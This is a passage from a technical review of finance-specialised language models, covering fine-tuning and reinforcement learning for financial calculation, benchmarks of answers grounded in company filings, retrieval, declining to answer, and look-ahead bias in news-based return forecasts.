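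In the failed example, the question was how much Black Knight's revenue would have grown from 2018 if its 2019 revenue had been $2,000 million. The answer is (2,000 − 1,114) ÷ 1,114, or 79.5%, which the mathematics version got right. The finance version ignored the hypothetical and used the real 2019 figure of $1,177.2 million, which gives about 5.7%. The merged model wrongly scaled up the 2018 revenue as well and ended with 0.81%. It also miscalculated the scaled 2018 figure as 1,974.5, when 1,114 × 2,000 ÷ 1,177.2 is about 1,893.

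These two cases fit the idea that finding the right figure and following the right procedure are separate skills that merging models can sometimes combine. They also show that a merged model can lose a skill that one of the original models had. Ueda and colleagues chose both as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often either outcome occurs. A few points gained by an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 also may not carry over to newer models.

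### Worked solutions and checkable answers

Continued pretraining on filings trains a model to predict the next word, and most words in filings have nothing to do with calculation. Since 2025, developers of small finance models have turned to training that rewards calculation more directly. They fine-tune a general model on worked solutions and often follow with reinforcement learning.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) built Fin-R1 by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 60,091 questions with worked solutions, in Chinese and English. DeepSeek-R1, a large general model that reasons before answering, wrote the solutions, and the team kept only those that a second general model rated good. Only about a quarter of the data was business problems that call for explicit reasoning, such as calculation from financial data, while more than half was basic financial knowledge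 and writing.

Reinforcement learning came next, using a method called GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers. A checker gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if the final figure is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score relative to its group:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If three of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each right answer scores +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

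The method needs questions whose answers a checker can judge reliably, such as "What was the percentage change?" rather than "Is this company well run?" Filings contain many figures, but someone still has to turn them into questions.

Liu and colleagues report that their model averaged 75.2 on financial reasoning tests, more than 17 points above other models of the same size. Some of its training questions came from public benchmarks, so part of that lead may come from practice on the same kinds of questions and answer formats.

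The developers of Fino1, another 2025 model, asked whether reasoning skills learned on general problems carry over to finance. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* reports that they found uneven gains across tasks with text, tables and equations.

### When fine-tuning makes a model worse

Training on worked solutions can also make a model worse at tasks it already does well. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, published in September 2026, tested recent general models before and after fine-tuning them on financial questions with written reasoning. The test used 778 questions from FINESSE-Bench, which covers CFA exams, trading and derivatives and includes 114 questions from FinQA.

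| Starting model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning held close to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 75.2 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 77.5 | 73.5 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 84.2 | not reported | 85.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on financial questions lowered the two smaller models' scores on such questions by 3.2 and 4.0 points, which shows forgetting within finance itself.

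The second method, self-distillation, uses the same data and settings but keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. The loss has two parts:

loss = 0.2 × error on the worked solution + 0.8 × difference from the original model's predictions

If a solution continues with "so" where the original model would have written "therefore", ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards "so". Thousands of such pushes change its weights without teaching it any finance. The second part of the loss counteracts these pushes, so a change has to reduce the error on the solution substantially to lower the total loss.

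Self-distillation raised scores by 1.0 to 2.8 points. On 778 questions, a score of about 75% has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the smallest gain, about eight questions, could easily be chance. The pattern across models is more convincing, since self-distillation improved every model it was applied to, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score each time.

An equal blend of a fine-tuned Qwen model and its original scored 76.1, which is 0.9 points above the original. The researchers give the fine-tuned model's score in that experiment as 73.1, but their table lists 72.0, so they may have used a different copy.

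Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, without fine-tuning first, raised the scores of two older models, Qwen3-1.7B from 56.0 to 59.0 and Qwen3-4B from 61.0 to 64.0. These 3.0-point gains over the starting models were the largest in the study, but they barely exceeded the 2.8 points from self-distillation, and the weaker Qwen models had more room to improve. Reinforcement learning on questions the self-distilled Gemma model usually got wrong added 0.4 points to its score, or about three more correct answers.

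The published table gives only the overall score, so it is unclear whether the models improved on calculations from filings or on exam knowledge. The researchers also did not train a copy on checkable questions from outside finance, which would have shown how much of the three points depends on the subject.

### Finance reasoning models against general models

If financial practice teaches something that general training lacks, a finance model should beat a general model of the same size and date. *FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of this. It uses templates for financial problems on 58 topics, such as compound interest, and a program fills in new numbers each time, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. An answer counts as right if it is within 5% of the correct figure.

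| Finance model | Final answers right | General model of the same size | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1, 7 billion parameters | 52.8 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 65.4 |
| DianJin-R1, 7 billion | 37.7 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 65.4 |
| Finance-Qwen, 7 billion | 31.6 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 65.4 |
| Finance-LLaMA, 8 billion | 25.2 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 32.7 |
| Fin-o1, 8 billion | 52.8 | Qwen3, 8 billion | 32.3 |

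Four of the five finance models did worse than the general model. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 both started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so their extra training seems to have hurt their performance on this test. The exception, Fin-o1, from the group behind Fino1, beat Qwen3 by 20 points on final answers but was slightly behind, at 41.5 against 43.3, on a combined score that mostly measures the intermediate steps.

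Some of these gaps may come from how the scoring program read the answers. It marked only 29.0% of DeepSeek-R1's final answers right, compared with 84.3% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. Such a strong reasoning model should not fail simple interest problems, so the program probably had trouble with its long answers. The same problem could have lowered Qwen3's score, which would make Fin-o1 look better by comparison. It could also have lowered the scores of Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, which learned from solutions in a similar style.

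*RealFin* (2026) assesses Fin-R1 more favorably. According to the paper, reinforcement learning lets a small model handle financial problems that usually need a larger one, and reduces its mistakes in arithmetic and logic.

RiskReason's one direct comparison is between DianJin-R1, which passed 14 of the 205 problems, and the Qwen2.5 model it started from, which passed 13. The test is too hard for both models to reveal much difference between them. Fin-o1 passed 59 problems (28.8%), but Yousefi and colleagues did not test its starting model, Qwen3-8B. The six general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed at least 80%. Their makers do not publish their sizes, but they are probably many times larger than any of the finance models.

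## Do the gains carry into answers that can be checked against a filing?

Financial training has not clearly improved grounded answers, in which a reader can trace every figure and claim to a supplied document. In the most direct comparison, three finance-trained models made fewer wrong claims than the models they were trained from, but their answers were no more faithful to the documents. Many failures begin earlier, when a search program retrieves the wrong page, and adapting search to finance has given mixed results.

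### One question about an annual report

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* tests research on company filings. One sample question is whether the American health insurer Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2025 or 2020, and what its medical loss ratio (the share of premiums spent on medical care) was in each year. Insurers that spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan, must refund the difference.

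For 2020 the ratio is $86,264 million of medical costs divided by $100,055 million of premium revenue, or 86.2%. A model that has to find this in the filings can go wrong at seven points:

| Step | What can go wrong | Could reading financial text help? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the passage | The search returns Centene's 2021 report, or another insurer's | Yes, if it improves the search model |
| Choose the row | Centene calls the ratio its "Health Benefits Ratio", and premium revenue is not total revenue | Yes, because this depends on wording |
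| Choose the year | The model reads the neighbouring column | A little, because the newest year usually comes first |
| Read the unit | The passage has lost its "in millions" heading, and the model assumes thousands | A little, through a sense of plausible sizes |
| Check for restatement | A later report has changed the 2020 figures | Only by teaching that companies do this |
| Calculate | The model divides wrongly | Hardly, as the FinQA results showed |
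| Decline if the document is missing | The model invents a ratio or recalls one | No, and it may hurt |

A unit mistake would not change the ratio, but it would make the medical costs wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Errors caused by restatement are harder to notice. When a company reorganises its divisions or corrects an error, it restates its figures for earlier years, so two genuine filings give different figures for the same year. A model that uses the older filing gives an answer that can be traced to a source but that the company has since replaced. Finance Agent includes questions that depend on restated figures but has no separate score for them.

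### Three finance models and their starting models

FinanceBench, which Patronus AI released in 2023, is the best-known early test of answers grounded in filings. It pairs questions about 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K filings (an 8-K reports a single important event) with answers and the passages that support them. Patronus AI found that GPT-4 Turbo with a search system incorrectly answered or declined to answer 81% of 150 sampled questions. That result is three model generations old, but researchers still use the questions.

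In 2025, Caillaut and colleagues used five sets of questions with supplied documents. Three were public, including FinanceBench, and Dragon LLM built the other two from investment fund and company registration documents. A general model graded each answer by splitting it into claims and checking them against the document and a reference answer. The table gives the original model's score first and the finance version's second.

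| Average over the five sets | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: claims the document supports | 0.90 → 0.84 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Accuracy: claims that match the reference | 0.87 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Completeness: reference claims included | 0.86 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| Error rate: claims the reference contradicts | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.21 → 0.12 | 0.21 → 0.18 |

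All three finance models made fewer errors than the originals, but none became more faithful. Caillaut and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test with a standard toolkit and two other judges, and the finance version scored one to four points below the original in all six comparisons. On factual correctness, the finance versions of Llama and Qwen scored slightly higher than the originals, while Gemma's scored lower.

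There are serious reasons to doubt the judging behind these numbers. Accuracy and error rate are both supposed to be shares of an answer's claims, yet for the original Llama they add up to 1.21, so the judge must have counted some claims in both groups or used different totals. The reference answers are also poor. The judge found support in the documents for only about 70% of their claims, 14 to 21 points lower than for the models' own answers.

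One example shows both problems. The supplied passage had a single row, "Net cash provided by operating activities", with the figures 5,641 and 9,108 and no column headings or unit. The question asked for the 2023 amount, and the reference answer was "$5,641 million". The finance version of Llama answered "$5,641", and the judge gave it 0.20 for faithfulness. The original Llama answered $9,108 in a full sentence and got 1.00.

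Caillaut and colleagues point out that both models were wrong, because nothing in the passage ties either figure to 2023. They suspect that the judge marks down short answers, which their training had encouraged. The finance model may have relied on the usual column order. That guess would often be right, but a reader couldn't check it against the passage. A grounded answer would have said that the year was missing.

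The experiment also can't isolate the effect of financial text, because about 8% of Dragon LLM's training samples were practice in answering from supplied documents, which the company included to reduce invented claims. Faithfulness did not rise even with that practice. A copy trained on the financial documents alone might have done better or worse.

### When the right passage is already there

*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, four of them specialised in finance, on 7,500 questions about filings by 43 companies from 2020 to 2025. A third of the questions need only one passage, a third compare companies in the same sector, and a third follow one company over several years. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions and reference answers, two models checked them, and people reviewed those that passed.

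In the first experiment, Jiang and colleagues supplied the right passages. An answer counted as correct only if it was complete and free of factual errors. Sound but incomplete answers counted as "partial". The second column is calculated from their published counts.

| Model | One passage: correct | One passage: factual error | Comparing companies: correct | Following years: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
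| Human experts | 92.4% | 0.7% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0% | 15.4% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 17.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.2% | 16.8% | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| Fin-R1, 7 billion parameters | 57.5% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Fino1, 14 billion | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 26.4% | 33.7% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| FinanceConnect, 13 billion | 7.1% | 43.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

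Fin-R1 gave more correct answers on single passages than any other model tested, including general models many times its size. But it made factual errors about as often as GPT-5, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Its lead came from leaving out less information, which matters to an analyst but doesn't make an answer more faithful to the document.

The fairest available comparison is between Fino1 and Qwen3 at 14 billion parameters, since Fino1's developers probably started from Qwen3-14B. Fino1 was correct 4.3 percentage points more often on single passages and made factual errors 7.6 points less often. With 2,500 questions, both gaps are much larger than chance would likely produce. On comparisons between companies, the two models scored about the same, at under 2%.

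Jiang and colleagues conclude that finance models are the most sensitive to harder tasks, and attribute this to training on one document at a time. The collapse looks more like a weakness of small models in general, because Qwen3-14B, which is not a finance model, fell just as far as Fino1, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.3%. The average comparison question comes with 5.6 passages of about 2,650 words each, or nearly 15,000 words.

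Mistakes in these longer tasks often involve assigning a figure to the wrong company or year. One model gave the right two percentages, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years. Another described a company's cash position as improving when it had worsened, because the model had used the trend of the adjacent company in the comparison.

On the questions about several companies or years, the finance models made fewer numerical errors than the open general models but invented claims more often than the other groups. Jiang and colleagues attribute the invented claims to guessing from familiar financial patterns, but they did not test that explanation, and two of the four finance models were weak at everything.

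### Finding the passage

When models were given the right passages, the best score on single-passage questions was 57.5%. When they had to work from the top five passages from a search, no model scored above 27%.

A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. An embedding model represents the question and each passage as lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how similar their numbers are to the question's. It can therefore match "medical loss ratio" to a page that only uses "Health Benefits Ratio", which a keyword search would miss. Extra training on financial text should help the model give such terms similar numbers, so the case for domain training is clearest in the search step.

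Embedding models are weaker at telling years apart, because the 2020 and 2021 versions of a paragraph may differ by only a few words and so have almost identical lists of numbers. If a company repeated a paragraph unchanged in six annual reports and the search ranked the copies at random, the right year would come first one time in six. A keyword search can match "2020" exactly.

Jiang and colleagues compared keyword search with a widely used general embedding model and a finance-adapted one. Each score is the percentage of the needed passages that appeared in the first ten results.

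| Search method | One passage | Comparing companies | Following years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 41.2 | 4.5 | 43.9 |
| General embedding model | 30.5 | 4.7 | 20.5 |
| Finance-adapted embedding model | 27.4 | 7.8 | 20.9 |

The finance-adapted model found fewer of the relevant passages than the other embedding model on single-passage questions, more on comparison questions, and about the same on multi-year questions. The two are not versions of one model, so these differences may have nothing to do with finance. Keyword search found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time on multi-year questions, against 74.7% for the finance-adapted model. But the finance-adapted model found evidence from several companies for 23.8% of comparison questions, against 10.4% for keyword search.

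Combining the keyword and finance-adapted rankings with equal weight made retrieval worse. The combined ranking found only 17.2% of the needed passages on single-passage questions. The two methods' top results hardly overlapped, so combining them pushed good passages down the list.

The results after search also depended on the model reading the passages. The finance-adapted search, with a second model re-sorting its results, put the right passage in the top five for 32.8% of single-passage questions. If models could answer only when they had that passage, and did so as accurately as when it was supplied, their scores would be 32.8% of the first column below:

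| Model | Right passage supplied | Expected after search | Actual after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.0% | 14% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 13% | 23.8% |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5% | 19% | 7.4% |

The general models did much better than expected. They may have remembered the facts or found them repeated in other passages, and questions whose passages are easy to find may also be easier to answer. Fin-R1 did far worse, which suggests that the wrong passages misled it. Its skill on a single clean page did not carry over to sets of five mixed pages.

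Replacing the general embedding model with the finance-adapted one raised GPT-5's score on these questions from 22.2% to 26.2% and lowered Fin-R1's from 10.8% to 7.4%. Each score is based on 500 questions, and the margins of error overlap.

*FinMTEB* (2025) is a broader test of embedding models, with 64 English and Chinese datasets covering seven tasks. It also introduces Fin-E5, an embedding model adapted to finance using generated training questions for different kinds of user, and reports that its results are competitive. The paper warns that some of the datasets may have been in the training text of the models it compares.

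Not all seven tasks involve search. An earlier paper on the same test, *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?* (2024), describes tasks that sort texts into categories or group similar sentences, using data such as the gold headlines from Sinha and Khandait. A model could therefore have a good average on FinMTEB and still do poorly on the problem that matters most for filings, telling apart near-identical paragraphs from different years.

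### Declining to answer

Sometimes the search finds nothing useful or a user's upload fails, and the model should say that it can't answer. Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025), in *Expect the Unexpected*, built a test of this called FailSafeQA. It has 220 questions on 10-Ks from 1998, 1999, 2017 and 2018, most with more than 16,000 tokens of filing text. Each question comes in several versions:

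- **Should answer:** the original question; the question with spelling mistakes, with missing words, or in everyday language; and the original question with a badly scanned filing.
- **Should decline:** the question with an unrelated filing, or with no filing at all.

Qwen2.5-72B, a general model, rated each response from 1 to 6, and a rating of at least 4 counted as acceptable. Robustness is the share of questions that got an acceptable answer in all five "should answer" versions. Grounding is the share of responses to the two "should decline" versions that were acceptable. Kamble and colleagues tested 24 models, including Palmyra-Fin, a finance model from their own company, Writer.

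| Model | Robustness | Unrelated filing | No filing | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

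Kamble and colleagues combine the two abilities in one score that gives more weight to grounding:

compliance = 1.25 × robustness × grounding ÷ (0.25 × grounding + robustness)

Palmyra-Fin's score is (1.25 × 0.83 × 0.80) ÷ (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.83) ≈ 0.81, the highest of the 24 models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.80. Palmyra-Fin's lead in grounding is about four of 440 responses, so the two effectively tied.

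Palmyra-Fin's main advantage was in handling unrelated filings, where it gave 13 more acceptable responses out of 220 than the Qwen model. It also declined writing tasks, such as blog posts, more reliably than any other model. When no filing was provided, it did no better than Gemini.

The test did not include a general model from Writer, so it can't show whether financial text made Palmyra-Fin better at declining to answer. General models differ from each other far more than Palmyra-Fin differs from the best of them. Two general Qwen models from the same family are 15 points apart on grounding, with the smaller one ahead. How developers train a model to respond seems to matter more than the subject of its training text. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

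Models also have to recognize when information is missing during a conversation. *K-FinHallu* (2026) tests whether models can detect invented answers in multi-turn Korean financial chats, where a question may refer back to an earlier one. It separates answers made up when the document lacks the evidence from four kinds of unsupported answer given when the document contains it.

### Memory against the document

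Domain pretraining could make a model's answers less grounded in the filing by giving it more memorized information to draw on. Knowledge of chief executives was one of BloombergGPT's clearest gains, but a model that has confidently memorized a name may repeat it even when the filing in the prompt names a successor. Similarly, a model trained on many of Centene's reports may give roughly the company's usual ratio without using the filing.

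One version of FailSafeQA gives the model no filing, which makes it a partial test because any specific figure in the answer must be remembered or made up. Most of the 24 models gave an unacceptable response in at least a third of cases. Kamble and colleagues did not separate correctly remembered facts from made-up ones, but both are failures for a reader who wants a checkable answer.

Tests that use real filings have trouble detecting when a model answers from memory, because the remembered figure usually matches the printed one. Editing a filing can make the two differ. If someone changed Centene's medical costs from $86,264 million to $76,264 million, the page would imply a ratio of 76.2%, and a model that still answered 86.2% would be relying on memory. Fin-RATE and Finance Agent leave the companies' figures unchanged, so a correct answer on either test does not prove that the model read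 it from the page.

### Tests that look for unsupported answers

Another approach is to have a second model check the first one's answer. PHANTOM (Kaur et al., 2025) measures how well models do this. According to *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), which builds on it, PHANTOM starts from passages of about 500 tokens in 10-Ks, 8-Ks, proxy statements and fund summaries filed with the SEC. Each passage comes with a question and an answer, and the checker has to decide whether the passage supports the answer. Longer passages make the task harder.

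Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on similar examples substantially improved its detection. As with sentiment and name-finding, the gain came from examples of the exact task, so it does not show that training on more filings would help.

PHANTOM provides little evidence about errors that swap one company for another. In its own breakdown, 81.3% of the errors misrepresent what the passage says, and *Beyond Binary Detection* notes that reviewers had criticised PHANTOM's thin coverage of other kinds, including company swaps.

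*FAITH* (2025) tests the answering model directly by hiding a figure in a company filing and asking the model to restore it from the rest of the document. In Black Knight's accounts, for instance, a sentence might say that revenue rose 5.7% to a hidden amount, and the model would have to find 1,177.2 in the table. Because filings are public, a model may have trained on the same one and could fill the gap from memory instead.

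FAITH kept only the hidden figures that three leading general models all judged answerable. The paper acknowledges that this probably removed the hardest cases, so the test may make models look more reliable than they are on a whole filing.

### The whole job: Finance Agent

Finance Agent combines all the steps. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) describes the original version, in which experts wrote 537 questions and the models had to find the filings themselves. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3%, at an average cost of $3.69 per answer, according to The Decoder. Developers soon began to cite the test. *IPO Finance Agent* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported a score of 60.0% when it launched GPT-5.5.

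Vals AI made the test harder in June 2026, with 927 questions, tighter limits on rounding and more work across several documents. Models can search the SEC's filing database and the web, read pages, look up share prices and use a calculator. Three general models grade the answers. An answer that fails a "dealbreaker" check gets no credit, and otherwise it gets partial credit.

| Version | Date | Highest score | Model |
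|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2025 | 48.3% | OpenAI o3 |
| 1.1 | May 2026 | 64.4% | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 2 | June 2026 | 57.9% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 2.1 | November 2026 | 69.5% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The May score comes from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* and the November score from its *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*. Scores dipped in June because the questions were harder. General models gained nearly 12 points over the next five months, though Vals AI may have changed the benchmark itself between versions 2 and 2.1.

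Good answers have also become cheaper. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $4.83 per question, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 67.5% for $0.18. The 38 highest-ranked models are all general models.

In June, models scored above 70% on earnings analysis and general questions about filings but in the low twenties on building financial models and analysing past acquisitions. Every model passed all the checks on fewer than 46% of questions, a share 11 to 13 points below its main score. That share would matter more to an analyst who had to rely on the answers without verifying them.

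A well-sourced answer can still lose marks. Vals AI's sample answer to the Centene question gives both ratios correctly, shows the division and links to the two 10-Ks. It scored 60 because it missed two checks, that Centene owed no rebate in 2025 and none in 2020. The answer says that the company as a whole owed none but that some of its state plans did, including one that paid out $87.5 million in Missouri. This is more detailed than the expected answer and arguably more accurate. The lost marks reflect a disagreement over what the question meant, which more training on financial text would not have settled.

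*IPO Finance Agent* applies the same method to registration statements, which companies file before first selling shares to the public, using SpaceX's as its case. A company that has never filed an annual report has fewer old figures that a model could have memorized, so reliance on memory should be less of a problem with these documents.

Developers of finance models are starting to aim for answers grounded in sources. Ant Group's *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin* presents a 124-billion-parameter model made by further training the general model Ling-3.0-flash on financial data, and describes its search as built around authoritative sources. Ant Group and the investment bank CICC also worked with more than 50 finance professionals to create FinFIRST, a test that scores the result, the method and whether key figures trace back to original documents. 凤凰网's *蚂蚁百灵推出金融增强模型Ling-3.0-flash-Fin，下周开源* (2026), a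 Chinese news report on the launch, describes the model's FinFIRST results as strong for its size. The only before-and-after figure it gives is a score on a broad index of general ability, which rose from 38 to 41.

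## Does training on past news make a model current, or its forecasts trustworthy?

Training on past news makes a model current only to the date of its newest article, and its answers go out of date from that day. It also makes many forecasting tests unreliable, because a model trained on news of an event can appear to predict it. In tests that avoid this error, models' scores for headlines still predicted next-day share returns. But most investors would have lost the profit to trading costs, and the profit shrank every year from 2021 to 2024.

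### Which knowledge ages

BloombergGPT's financial documents run from 1 March 2007 to 31 July 2022. Each one carries a date, but Wu and colleagues did not use the dates in training, so the model could tell which of two conflicting statements was newer only from their wording. The collection leans towards recent years, with about 36 billion tokens for 2021 against 12 billion for 2008. Even so, about 84% of the text dates from before Jane Fraser replaced Michael Corbat as head of Citigroup in early 2021. BloombergGPT could not have named any chief executive appointed after July 2022.

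Accounting rules change less often, and a model is less likely to reflect the changes. In 2019, American public companies began recording most operating leases as liabilities on their balance sheets. About 59% of the filing text in BloombergGPT's collection dates from before that year, so a model asked whether a retailer's shop leases count as liabilities has been trained on more pages that follow the old rule than the new one.

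Arithmetic does not change and the tone of ordinary business prose changes slowly, so the age of the 2008 to 2010 news used to train Araci's FinBERT matters less than it might seem. Older encoder models still performed adequately on the recent press releases that Bisharat and Hean collected.

A model with an old cutoff (the date of its last training text) may also make up an answer instead of indicating that it has none. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a model with a 2024 cutoff about Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic released in February 2025, and the model made up an answer.

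### More training or a supplied document

Continued pretraining can give a model knowledge of newer events. Xie and colleagues asked the original Pythia and FinPythia, which was trained further on news up to 2022, about the Federal Reserve's "latest policy to fight inflation". Pythia described a plan to buy $40 billion of financial instruments, which resembles a bond-buying programme from 2012. FinPythia correctly said that the Fed was raising interest rates in September 2022, but it described the rises as a quarter of a percentage point, when that month's rise was three quarters of a point.

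This is one sample answer, and Xie and colleagues did not compare it with Pythia's answer when the prompt includes the Fed's statement. For a fact of this kind, supplying the statement should work better than further training, because the statement contains the exact figure and can be replaced in seconds, whereas FinPythia took 18 days to train. Further training also doesn't remove the older articles' influence from the weights.

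Supplying documents does depend on the search finding the right ones, which often failed in the Fin-RATE tests.

### How a model "forecasts" news it has read

On 11 January 2021, the video-game retailer GameStop announced three new directors. Suppose a researcher gives that headline to a model whose training text runs to July 2022 and asks whether the news is good for the share price. The headline alone supports a mildly positive answer. But the training text also includes many articles about how GameStop's shares rose from about $20 to nearly $350 by 27 January, which makes "good" a much more likely answer. The researcher would then count hindsight as a successful forecast.

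A small amount of memory is enough to distort a backtest, which tests a trading rule on past dates. Suppose 100 headlines from 2021, such as "Company X reports results tomorrow", carry no useful information, and each share then moves 3% up or down.

| | Right | Wrong | Average gain per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no memory of the outcomes | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Model that remembers 20 outcomes and guesses the other 80 | 60 | 40 | (60 × 3% − 40 × 3%) ÷ 100 = 0.6% |

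*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) reports that backtested returns often collapse once the test period extends past the model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't remember the outcomes of news from after that date, so it loses the gain that came from remembering them.

### Testing models on what nobody could have predicted

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define the error by splitting an outcome into two parts:

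outcome = best forecast from the information available at the time + surprise

Nothing known when a forecast is made can be correlated with the surprise in the outcome, so a model whose forecasts are correlated with the surprise must be using later information. Researchers cannot normally separate the surprise from the predictable part of an outcome, so Sarkar and Vafa chose cases in which almost the whole outcome was a surprise.

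In the first test, Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, was given transcripts of earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each company's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared 3.6 times as often as when the model predicted risks for 2019. The second test used candidates' biographies to predict US House elections decided by margins of 0.5% to 2%. The model picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time, although its accuracy in such close races should be near 50%.

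Failing one of these tests proves that a model uses future information, but a model that passes may still use it. Sarkar and Vafa also found that telling the model to ignore later events did not stop the leaks. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) cites their work and a 2025 paper by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu on memorised economic data as strong evidence that a forecasting test must start after the model's training cutoff.

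### Hiding the company's name

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tried a cheaper remedy. They replaced company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah", along with product names such as "Xbox" that would give a company away. GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021, then judged whether each headline was good or bad for the share price. A simulated strategy bought shares with good news, sold short those with bad news, and held both for a day. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.)

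Returns are in basis points (hundredths of a per cent) per day. The last column gives the probability of a gap this large if hiding names made no difference.

| Headlines | Period | Names shown | Names hidden | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | 2015 to September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.07 |
| Reuters, large companies | 2015 to September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.02 |
| Collected from the web | October 2021 to 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
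| Reuters, large companies | October 2021 to 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.06 |

Hiding names should have lowered returns in the first two rows if the model had been profiting from memory. Returns rose instead. Glasserman and Lin conclude that general knowledge about a company distracts the model from the headline, and that this costs more than look-ahead bias gains. (For the Reuters headlines they give the rise as 4.37 points, but that is the gap between the standard deviations. The gap between the returns is 3.1.)

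A model's memory of later events can make its short-term forecasts worse. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 rated the headline bad for Allergan, but good once the name was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% the next day, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. The model may have remembered the collapse, which would not have helped someone selling the next day.

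The experiment measures only the net effect of memory and distraction, so some look-ahead bias may be present in every row. Removing names also does not always hide the company. Sarkar and Vafa removed names from segments of earnings calls, and a model still identified 70% of the companies, though a single headline gives fewer clues than a call.

### Models that stop reading on a fixed date

Researchers can also train a separate model for each year, using only text that existed by then. He, Lv and colleagues (*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, 2025) built two such families, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, and found modest look-ahead bias in a test of return prediction. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tested the chat versions by asking them about American presidents. They correctly answered 67 of 83 questions about years inside their training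 period, and none correctly named a later president.

Yan and colleagues trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each on about 100 billion tokens. Instruction data can also leak information from after a model's cutoff, because a modern model that writes the answers was trained on text about later events. The team therefore limited each answer to words from a document of the right year, plus simple connecting words.

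They tested their models and two other date-limited families on 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the fair version, they used the previous year's model to judge each year's headlines, and in the biased one they used the 2024 model for all of them. The table uses the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, scaled to a year.

| Model | Sharpe ratio, fair | Sharpe ratio, biased | Return per standard deviation of the score, fair | Same, biased |
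|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 3.20 | 3.65 | 28.3 | 33.0 |
| PIT, 4 billion parameters | 3.37 | 3.52 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| PIT, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 1.46 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| ChronoGPT, instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 1.22 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

For the two strong models, reading the future raised the Sharpe ratio by 4% to 14%. Yan and colleagues emphasise a larger number, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points for DatedGPT. It comes from this regression:

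next-day return = β₁ × fair score + β₂ × (biased score − fair score) + company and date effects

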